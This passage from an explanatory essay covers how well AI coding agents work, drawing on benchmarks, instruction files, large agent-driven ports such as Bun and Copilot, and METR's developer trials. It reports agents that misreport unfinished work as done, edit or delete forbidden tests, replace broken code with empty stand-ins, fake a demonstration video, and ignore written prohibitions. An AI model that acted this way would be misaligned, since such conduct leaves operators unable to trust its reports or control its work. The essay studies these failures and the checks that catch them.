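| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 got better at telling the two kinds of report apart without asking more needless questions. Llama came to ask about nearly everything, Deepseek-v2 asked less when told that asking was critical, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all. When the prompt didn't mention asking questions, the models almost never asked any. A developer who types only a vague request should therefore expect a result closer to the "hidden" one than to the "interaction" one.

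The quality of the questions varied too. The Sonnet models usually read the code first and then asked about four questions, mostly on how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, including some it could have answered from the code, but got roughly the same amount of information. In the discount code example, it is worth asking a developer whether the discount applies to shipping, but the model can find out which file calculates the total by reading the code.

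The experiment may overstate the problem in some ways and understate it in others. The shortened reports left out more technical detail than real users' vague reports tend to, which makes the drop look larger. But the models had probably seen some of these public bugs in training, and Qwen 3 Coder filled gaps from memory, which makes the drop look smaller. The simulated user was also patient and had every answer that the original report contained. A real user who wrote a vague request because she hadn't decided what she wanted could not have answered the agent's questions.

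The models are now old, and newer benchmarks use longer conversations. In *SWE-DIVE* (2026), simulated users with different personas guide the agent through a task. *UserSWE* (2026) also tests agents in multi-turn conversations.

### What an instruction file adds

Developers can put the answers to recurring questions in an instruction file for the agent. Companies that make agents recommend this, and more than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents solve more tasks.

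The researchers tested four combinations of model and harness: Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and a small Qwen model in Qwen Code. Each attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench, once with no instruction file and once with a file that a model had written using the harness's own command for creating one. The popular projects in SWE-bench had no instruction files written by their developers, so the researchers also built a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that did. On those tasks, they compared having no file, a model-written file and the developers' own file.

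| Instruction file | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, SWE-bench tasks | −0.5% | +20% |
| Written by a model, new tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Supplied by the project's developers, new tasks | +2.4% | about +19% |

None of the three changes in success is statistically significant. The developers' files did better than the models' files on the same tasks (p = 0.038), and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the researchers made four such comparisons and one of four is fairly likely to look significant by luck. It is far more certain that the models' files increased cost.

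Agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests and searched more of the project, which helps explain the higher cost. But overviews of the project, which most of the files included, didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini used steps to find and read the instruction file, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already given it the contents.

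The study probably underestimates how much good instruction files help. For the new tasks, the researchers had a model rewrite each task description to be detailed and precise, which left less for a file to add. An instruction to use the shop's time zone, for example, can't help if it's already in the task description. The researchers also judged success by tests alone, while the engineers whose files Dong and colleagues studied mostly asked for things that tests don't measure, such as reusing existing code. The sample of 552 attempts with the developers' files (138 tasks × 4 agents) was also small. Confirming a gain of 2.4 percentage points could take thousands of attempts, though comparing results task by task reduces the number.

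A study of Codex agents found instead that instruction files saved time and tokens. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) criticises that study for not controlling how the file reached the agent, and compares two methods: putting the whole file into the context window from the start, and giving the agent a hint about where to look things up.

Gloaguen's group recommends leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to what the project doesn't already explain. That seems sensible for tasks like theirs. A team with unusual conventions might still want a longer file, since the agents followed the instructions in the files.

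Over long sessions, though, agents don't always follow their written instructions. When Luu was running several agents at once, a few times a day one would do something his AGENTS.md file explicitly ruled out. A friend, Yossi Kreinin, suggested adding a note at the bottom of the file telling the agent to re-read its instructions after compaction, when the harness condenses old text. After Luu added it, the violations fell to one every week or two. Luu says the note may have been a superstition, because he no longer seems to need it. Either it never worked and he had been unlucky before, or the companies that make the agents have since built something similar into their products.

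Chance probably doesn't explain the drop, because ten days with only one breach would be almost impossible if breaches had continued at two a day. But Luu was estimating from memory, and an update to the model or harness could have come at about the same time as the note. To find out whether the note caused the drop, he would have had to run similar agents with and without it over the same weeks.

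Luu also estimates that an agent breaks each clear, strict prohibition in its instruction file roughly once every 100 days it works. Someone with 10 agents and 10 rules would see about one breach a day, which is tolerable if a person reviews the work. With 1,000 agents and the same rules, there would be about 100 a day. Two people whose agents break rules at the same rate could therefore disagree about whether instruction files work.

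### SWE-CoWork: most of the tests, few of the assignments

In a company, the information an agent needs may be spread among several people. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 assignments of this kind, each in a different open-source project. The agent joins a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, each with their own responsibilities and limited knowledge. It has to find out what to build, resolve conflicting information and write the code.

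According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news article on the study, the agent gets a handover text of a little over 200 words and has eight hours. It can consult a project board, documents, old chats and past code changes, but the key requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues, all played by GPT-5.6 Terra. The jobs are much bigger than those in SWE-bench Verified, with reference solutions that add almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average.

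| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Both figures can be true because an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. Suppose an assignment has six requirements and the agent has an independent 63% chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all six is 0.63⁶, or about 6%, even though it meets almost two-thirds of the requirements on average.

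The same pattern appears when agents have no colleagues to consult. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) compares the result with a benchmark from the payments company Stripe, where agents averaged 78.1% on payment integrations but passed every required check in only 29.4% of runs.

Lei's team also gave two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start, which is the test most relevant to the value of a specification. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for both. GPT-6 Astra reached almost 79%, but it still completed exactly 8 assignments.

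That is surprising, because with six independent requirements and a 79% chance of meeting each, the agent would meet all six about 24% of the time (0.79⁶), or in 24 of the 101 assignments instead of 8. Run-to-run variation could hide a gain of three or four assignments, but is unlikely to hide one of 16. Better information must have helped the agent meet more requirements mostly in assignments where it still failed at least one other.

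Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason, according to Cornelißen, is that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. But the agent knew the requirement in 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could link to one. In 49 runs, it stopped before finishing the work.

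Opus 5.5 also reported 826 requirements as done, of which 255 (31%) failed their tests. This may be the most troublesome result for an operator. She could finish a job that is 79% complete fairly quickly if she knew which parts were missing, but if she relied on the agent's report, she would look in the wrong places.

Agents didn't always obey clear prohibitions either. In 15 of 94 assignments that forbade changes to existing tests, they changed or deleted test code. Raising the effort level may not help much. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday office work in simulated organisations, found that higher effort led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back.

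Opus 5.5 is clearly better than the models in the 2025 experiment at seeking missing information. But DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues no messages on average and obtained barely 2% of the requirements they held.

A low agent score in a simulated company also doesn't show that a person would have done well there. When professionals took the agent's place in *CoworkerBench* and worked alone, they fully passed only 6.2% of workdays, although they were new to the company and the clock ran eight times faster than real time. The best agent solved 68.2% of the tasks on a single run. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of simulated workdays, while 13 of the 18 models tested solved fewer than 20%. Requiring everything to be right therefore doesn't always produce single-digit scores, and the size of the SWE-CoWork assignments probably explains much of that benchmark's low completion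 rate.

### Common mistakes, and which skills go out of date

Max Bittker, the benchmark builder whom Luu consulted about noise, gave him a list of mistakes he often sees among people who conclude that an agent can't do a job:

1. They have a badly configured set-up, such as an old model, a lot of add-ons and extra standing instructions, or an unusual environment that the model has trouble with.
2. They fill the context window with clutter by doing everything in one very long chat with a lot of backtracking, or by working in a messy folder.
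3. They add requirements by accident through loose wording. Someone who wants a game might send the agent off to build a system for matching players before the game itself exists.
4. They don't know what they want or when the work will be done, so they give too little detail and keep changing the requirements as they go.

Bittker's list comes from experience, and he doesn't say how common each mistake is. The experiments support parts of it. The gains from asking questions in *Ambig-SWE* show that too little detail hurts results, and the AGENTS.md study suggests that many extra instructions raise costs. Bittker's third mistake is harder to test by removing text from a request, because the mistake is including a detail that shouldn't be there.

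The experiments also show limits to what better prompting can do. The 16-point gain in SWE-CoWork is large, but the agent finished no additional assignments. Longer instructions reliably cost more, but the evidence that they make agents fail more often is weaker. The drops with model-written files could be due to chance, and Gloaguen's group found no significant effect of a file's length. The added instruction that most clearly did harm told Claude Code to write less.

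Newer models also need less help with some things. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of tasks when it had asked the user which files to change and 37.9% when it hadn't, a gap of almost 22 points. For Sonnet 4, the gap was about 6 points (67.2% and 60.8%). The models chose when to ask, so the tasks in each group may have differed in difficulty. Still, you would expect a smaller gap from a model that is better at finding the right files by itself.

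Several of Luu's own techniques have gone out of date this way. In 2024, he got better results by running a simple loop that executed the model's code and sent it back until the tests passed. Coding agents now do this by default. He thinks much of the skill in using agents is working around their failures, which the companies try to remove with each release, so he doubts that people who start late will be far behind.

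One of Luu's current techniques is to ask agents for proof. When he asked them to explain when a bug had entered a program, about half of their explanations were completely wrong, even after several independent rounds of analysis. When he asked them to check the explanation by running code, most of the wrong ones disappeared. Adding that one-sentence request to a simple prompt worked better than having several agents analyse the problem and check one another. These are Luu's impressions, not the results of a controlled comparison.

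Telling a model facts about the job is less likely to become unnecessary as models improve than using tricks of wording. GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, still gained 16 points from a full list of requirements. A better model may work out which file calculates the total, but if the shop's owner hasn't told anyone whether the discount covers shipping, the model can only ask or guess.

Luu thinks benchmark makers increasingly leave such help out on purpose, so that the agent gets a request like one from an inexperienced user. That suits companies that want their products to work for everyone. But a professional who knows how to work around a common failure will do so, and can get a very different result from the same model on the same task.

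## Software built by one person with agents: tests and other checks

A professional can also work around an agent's failures by making its mistakes show up quickly. In 2026 several programmers described large projects they had done this way, with results far beyond what agents achieve alone. Jarred Sumner gave the most detailed account. In May he used agents to convert Bun, a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the conversion took 11 days.

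### How Sumner ported Bun

In Zig, programmers have to free memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. If they forget, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory, and if they free something too early or twice, the program can crash. Bun had many such bugs. Rust's *compiler*, the software that turns source code into a working program, adds most of this cleanup automatically and rejects a lot of code that would misuse memory. Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take three engineers about a year, with no time for bug fixes or new features, so he had never seriously considered one.

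In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that he chose a literal translation that kept the structure of the Zig code and left improvements for later. That way, the team would recognise its own program, and any change in behaviour would probably be a mistake. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needs each piece of data and recorded that in a second file. Sumner read both the guide and the second file.

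Before converting all 1,448 files, he tried the process on three. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate context windows, saw only the change and not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled without errors but freed memory while another part of the program still needed it.

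At the peak, 64 agents were writing about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of the code worked. Sumner put it through increasingly demanding checks. It had to compile, which meant fixing about 16,000 errors, then start up and run basic commands, and finally pass Bun's existing tests on Linux, macOS and Windows. Those tests are written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so they run on both versions. On one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million individual checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and on 14 May all the tests passed.

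Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and, when something went wrong, changing their instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. He compared much of the Rust code with the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. Before merging, he tried commands himself and confirmed that the tests were running, because an agent can disable a failing test instead of fixing the code.

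The agents needed this supervision. Two minutes into the full run, they began undoing one another's unfinished work with version-control commands, so Sumner banned the commands. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within a few hours. The tests also crashed the machine several times, since some start about 10,000 processes or fill the disk.

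The AI work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. He therefore had a commercial interest in a good result. But Bun's code is public, and Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June.

### What the tests missed

The port is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, and the team has fixed them all. Most of these bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

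Programmers often write *assertions*, lines that stop the program if something that should be true isn't. In Bun's Zig code, everything inside an assertion runs in every version of the program. The released version leaves out the Rust form that Claude chose, including any code inside it. One such assertion also added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer edits it, so the refresh worked in the debugging version but sometimes failed in the released one.

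In another place Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Bun's tests evidently didn't include a project that big.

The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. In a test that builds the same small project 2,000 times in a row, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Some of the improvement came from work the team did after the port. The team had agents do 11 rounds of security review and began *fuzzing* the parts of Bun that read files, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 fixes.

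### GitHub's rewrite of Copilot

GitHub took a slower route when it rewrote the harness behind Copilot, its coding agent. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the company replaced the old code piece by piece in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while old and new parts ran side by side. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) adds that each pull request covered one component and that GitHub shipped 135 releases during the work.

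| | Bun | Copilot harness |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size of the Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |
| AI cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate for doing it by hand | 3 engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

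Frequent releases can be another check. If users report a new fault a day after a release, the team has only a short list of recent changes to search. To release this often, GitHub had to maintain temporary links between the two languages, which Sumner had wanted to avoid.

GitHub advertised the result as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". The engineer, Stephen Toub, led the port and estimated that his own share took about three weeks. Toub's teammates also reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the harness to other software (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). Nobody read all 800,000 lines. If all the Rust code arrived in those 128 pull requests, they averaged at least 6,250 lines each, compared with about 17 for the human fixes in METR's review of SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers can check the design of a change that large and read the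 risky parts, but they have to rely on tests for much of the rest.

In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Rewrites suit agents well because the old program is a working specification. An agent can run the original or read its code to find out what should happen in an unusual case. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour, and several of Bun's regressions fit that description. Chacon, in *Grit*, reports a third such rewrite, a Rust version of the version-control program Git that passes all of Git's own tests.

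### Why a check makes an unreliable agent usable

Suppose an agent gets a step right 60% of the time. A test accepts every correct result and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, and the agent starts again after each rejection. Out of 100 attempts, 60 are right and pass, 32 are wrong and fail, and 8 are wrong but pass. So 60 of the 68 accepted results, or 88%, are right.

More attempts make it more likely that a result passes, but they can't raise the 88%, because every result goes through the same test. With up to three attempts, the developer gets a correct result about 85% of the time, a wrong one that looks correct 11% of the time, and no passing result 3% of the time. A perfect check would raise the 85% to the 94% calculated earlier, and she would know about every failure.

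The errors that a test misses matter much more in a long project. Here is what happens if a job has 20 steps and the agent repeats each one until something passes:

| Wrong results that the check misses | Accepted steps that are right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 60% | 1 in 27,000 |
| 20% | 88% | 8% |
| 4% | 97% | 59% |
| 1% | 99% | 88% |

The agent is equally unreliable in every row. A better check alone takes the job from practically impossible to likely.

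Adding a second check that also misses 20% of errors moves a developer from the 20% row to the 4% row if the two checks miss errors independently (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. Sumner's two reviewers were both Claude, so they probably shared some blind spots with each other and with the agent that wrote the code. Hiding that agent's reasoning from the reviewers removes one reason for them to make the same mistake. Bun's tests were a more independent check because the team had written them for the Zig version.

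The check also has to be quick. In the example, getting a result that passes takes about 1.5 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.68). If a test takes ten seconds, the extra half an attempt hardly matters. If the only check is a developer reading the code for an hour, she spends about an hour and a half on each step and might have written the code herself in that time.

In real attempts, unlike in this example, an agent usually sees why it failed, which makes its next attempt better than a fresh start. It is also trying to pass the check, so it may find a wrong answer that passes. The empty functions in Bun passed the compiler for this reason. Sumner found them because he was reading the output, though the later tests would probably have exposed many of them.

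### Luu's randomised tests

Bun came with a large set of tests, but most projects don't. Luu builds the checks first and relies on them instead of reading every line. He learned this approach at Centaur, a small company that designed processors, where engineers didn't review one another's code unless somebody asked. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock, and most of those machines were generating new tests. Fewer than one serious bug a year reached customers. The engineers once read all the code together as an experiment and found only a handful of bugs.

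Centaur had as many test engineers as designers, and Luu estimates that testing took 55% of the company's effort. An ordinary software team that drops code review but does far less testing than that shouldn't expect the same result. Luu says the method has worked on every kind of software people told him it couldn't work for, but he gives no figures for those projects.

A randomised test checks a rule that should always hold, rather than an example with a known answer. Even a careful acceptance test of the web shop's discount code missed a $46 refund on an order that had cost $42, because the developer hadn't thought about refunds. A randomised test could place thousands of orders with different goods, discounts, cancellations and refunds, and check after each step that the shop hasn't refunded more than it charged. The developer wouldn't need to foresee that discounts and refunds might clash,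 but she would need to think of the rule and make sure the test issues refunds.

Luu finds agents bad at that last part. When he asks one for a randomised test, the test usually finds real bugs within minutes but leaves out basic situations that a person would cover even in a hurry. He has to explain which inputs to vary and how to combine them. Compiler engineer Em Chu told him that agents are just as bad at writing ordinary tests, because they don't keep looking for other things that could go wrong.

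Agents also report bugs that don't exist. Luu has other agents repeatedly check each alleged bug without relying on the first agent's conclusion. He gives some of them different roles, including arguing against the finding. The agents can also inspect evidence such as a video of the fault. His acquaintance Dennis Snell spent a day sorting through bug reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had produced for Snell's employer, and many were worthless. Luu was using what appeared to be a weaker model at the time and had no known false alarms. He concludes that a good setup around a model matters at least as much as having the newest one.

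Luu requires an agent to test its explanation of a bug by running code, but this works only if the test uses the real program. In 2025, Luu asked an agent which change had broken a feature. After several impossible answers, it gave a plausible one, said a test had confirmed it, and produced a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions himself and found that the agent had staged the demonstration in an artificial browser. He now has separate agents look at a video and at the code that made it.

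Even with these precautions, Luu's groups of agents get less done if he leaves them alone for several days. They need information from outside, such as customer complaints or his own corrections. At work he built a system that turns customer support tickets into pull requests and tries to add a test for each bug it finds. His colleagues still review every fix, and so far they know of no false alarms.

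### How Luu built an Azul program

Tests can check whether a program follows the rules of a board game, but not how well it plays. Luu had this problem when he used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to build a program that plays Azul, a tile-placing board game. He knew nothing about writing such programs. After about 5 hours of his time, the program reached what he considers superhuman play, and after about 20 it was well beyond every other Azul program he knew of. The Azul world champion told him that the program seemed to be the stronger player, but that a proper test would need slower games.

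The program learned by playing against itself, and the obvious ways to measure its progress were misleading:

- *Loss*, the usual measure of a network's errors during training, could fall without the program winning more games.
- A new version could beat all the earlier ones and be no better against people or programs with a different style. Luu saw that apparent gains of 1,000 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, could come about this way. A lead that size means scoring about 99.7% against the weaker player.
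- No superhuman Azul program was available as an opponent.

Luu didn't trust any single number, so he plotted whatever seemed relevant, looked for something odd, made a change and plotted everything again. He admits the process wasn't rigorous. Testing each idea separately would have been more careful, but he was training the program on a laptop and wanted to spend as little of his own time as possible.

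Luu also looked for the cause of each flaw in the program's play. At one point the program nearly always opened in column 2 of the grid. It had learned that this column was the best on average, so its practice rarely included games in which another column won. Luu sometimes swapped the columns partway through a practice game, so that an almost full column 2 became an almost full column 4. Lowering the value the program gave to column 2 would have hidden the problem. With the swaps, the program learned that completing column 4 could win, then that it was worth building up earlier, and eventually that it could be worth opening there. Its play improved in general, not just in the opening.

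Other people had spent more time building Azul programs with agents and ended up with weaker ones. One of them had published his instructions to Claude, so Luu could see what had gone wrong. When the program made a terrible move, he had Claude block that particular move, but the underlying fault kept producing other bad moves.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did no better when Luu left them to work alone, and both failed at the larger version of his game task. Many of the approaches they proposed were ones GPT had suggested months before. This may be partly because most online tutorials on the subject are unreliable, and models are trained on text like that. Agents are also bad at interpreting data, which was most of Luu's job on this project. In an unrelated analysis, Opus 4.8 reported that one task was using 514% of the available resources. A person would see immediately that something was wrong,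 but an agent that relies on that number may spend days improving the wrong thing.

### What happened without a design

Lalit Maganti's essay *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* (2026) describes a project where the design was the hard part. Maganti wanted good tools for checking and formatting queries to SQLite, a widely used database, but had put off building them for years, partly because it meant working through more than 400 grammar rules. Claude Code made that tedious work manageable and soon produced a working prototype of the tools, which he called syntaqlite.

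But the code was so disorganised that he threw it away and started again. Because an agent could reorganise the code at any time, he had kept postponing decisions about its structure, which made it increasingly hard to think clearly about the project. The second time, he made many more of the decisions himself. That took longer, but it gave him a library he was willing to release.

Maganti found agents very good at writing code when he knew what he wanted, and sometimes worse than useless when he didn't. He thinks the difference is that code has a right answer, at least locally, because it compiles and passes its tests. No test can show that a structure will still make sense after a year of changes. Sumner and Toub mostly avoided this problem because each was porting a program that had already been designed.

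### Why the success stories may mislead

People usually write about projects like these only when they work. A developer whose 11-day port failed would probably delete it without publishing an account. Failures do occasionally become public. Luu mentions that Yegge, who created Gas Town, a tool for running many agents at once, later wrote that he had never managed to build anything with it. Nobody knows how many attempts fail for each success like Bun, so these accounts can show that such projects are possible but not how often they succeed.

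They also have no control group. Sumner didn't run the port again without the reviewing agents or ask another engineer to direct the same agents, which is understandable at $165,000 a run. His success could therefore have several explanations, including a new model, an unusually good test suite and his own experience. He had done a similar port before, when he wrote the first version of Bun himself, starting with a line-by-line translation of another project. The estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand come from the people who ran the projects.

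Luu's Azul project comes closest to a comparison, because agents working alone failed at the kind of job they completed under his direction. Other people's programs were weaker, which also suggests that the operator made a difference. But Luu didn't choose those people at random or give them the same model, and they may have been less interested in beating a world champion.

Ports with complete test suites are also unusually easy to check. OpenAI has described a product that three engineers built from scratch with its agents. In five months they merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the code grew to about a million lines. So agents can produce code on this scale without an old program to copy. But those numbers measure how much code the engineers accepted, not how much of it was right, and there was no earlier version to compare it with.

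## METR's trials of experienced developers with and without AI

Sumner and Toub could only estimate how long their ports would have taken without agents. METR, which ran the maintainer review of SWE-bench Verified, has twice tried to measure how AI affects the time developers take. It randomly assigned experienced developers to do some of their normal tasks with AI and others without it. In the first trial, in early 2025, the developers took longer with AI but believed it had saved them time. In the second, they appeared to work faster with AI, but METR considers the result unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

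### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. If so, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted the finished work for their project's usual review, made the changes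 reviewers asked for, and reported the total time. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. At that rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the 100 minutes to 76, and afterward they thought it had cut them to 80. Outside experts who read a description of the trial were even further off, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine learning experts 62.

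The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to learn from experience because a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it.

Errors in the reported times don't seem to explain the result. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, Becker and colleagues calculated a slowdown of 25% using the length of the recordings and 24% using the times developers reported.

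### Why the tasks took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found support for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. With only 246 tasks, they couldn't test each cause properly, and they call this part of their work speculative.

The first of the five is the developers' excessive optimism about AI. Without it, the slowdown would be hard to explain, because the developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks where METR allowed it. Anyone who noticed that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it, and the average effect would then have been close to zero.

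Two more causes of the slowdown concern what the developers knew. AI slowed them down more on kinds of task they had done often. One developer who was new to Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in version control, thought AI had saved three hours on a task involving them. The developers also had unwritten knowledge of their projects, such as which odd-looking line of code an old file format depended on, which the models lacked. One developer said AI behaved like a new contributor.

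The other two causes are the size of the projects and the unreliability of the models. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it.

Most of these causes would be weaker in other settings. An agent that can find the code for invoice dates would help a developer who joined the web shop last week more than it would help the developer who wrote that code. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

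One of the nine unsettled causes is that developers may have given up some speed for comfort. Several said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A developer may have good reason to like a tool that makes work less tiring, even if the work takes longer. But a preference for comfort would not explain why the developers also thought they worked faster with AI.

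The developers may also have done more than each task required. With AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected the task to take, although this could be chance (p = 0.16) and longer code isn't necessarily better. But the developers who admitted to doing extra work were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work had caused the slowdown.

### Whether practice with Cursor helped

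One objection is that the developers didn't know how to use Cursor. Only 44% had used it before the trial, although nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. METR gave the developers basic training and occasional feedback.

The data offer little support for this objection. Developers who already knew Cursor were slowed down about as much as those who didn't. Leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made no real difference, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use.

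Only one developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was faster with AI. Perhaps the tool speeds up work only after long practice. But one person's result could come from an unusually suitable project, an easy run of tasks or luck. Becker and colleagues suggest another explanation. People who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at working without it, so they would look faster with AI even if they had gained no skill in using it.

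Fifty hours of use is little more than a working week, so the trial can't show the effect of a year of daily use. Later studies of users' sessions have much more data on expertise, but they didn't randomly assign those users to work with or without AI.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, joined by 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, and random assignment again decided whether they could use AI on each task.

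| | First trial | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time when AI was allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign in the table means that tasks took less time with AI. METR (2026) reports "a speedup of -18%" for returning developers, which means that a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 82 minutes with it. At that rate, a developer would complete about 22% more tasks in the same time (100 ÷ 82 ≈ 1.22).

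Both intervals for the follow-up include zero, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objected to posts that cited the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

There is stronger evidence that something changed between the trials than that AI sped developers up in the second one. If the two results are independent, the difference between +19% and −18% is about 2.3 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large about once in 40 tries. The comparison isn't quite fair, because six of the original developers didn't return, and they may have been the ones AI slowed most. It also doesn't show what caused the change. By late 2025 the models had improved, many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and the returning developers had months more practice.

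### The developers and tasks that stayed out

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its figures, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

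Leaving out even one task of that kind can greatly change the estimated saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5%, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, a saving of half. METR's method averages the proportional change across tasks, so it would show a saving of about 24%. If she leaves out the long task, both calculations show 5%.

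Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, and large, open-ended tasks that were hard to define in advance.

METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to put up with the inconvenience of taking part. Some left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the hardest ones, the tasks completed without AI would be easier than those completed with it, making AI look less helpful than it was.

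Several developers also found it difficult to record their time when they used agents. An agent might work on a bug for 40 minutes while the developer works on another task. If she spends five minutes on the bug herself, she could report either five minutes or 45. If fixing the bug by hand takes 20 minutes, her choice determines whether AI appears to have saved time or wasted it.

The developers held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most, which would make the measured speed-up too small if they judged correctly. But the first trial had shown that such expectations can be badly wrong. If expected savings were unrelated to actual savings, leaving out those tasks would make little difference to the estimate.

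### How much depends on the person or the task

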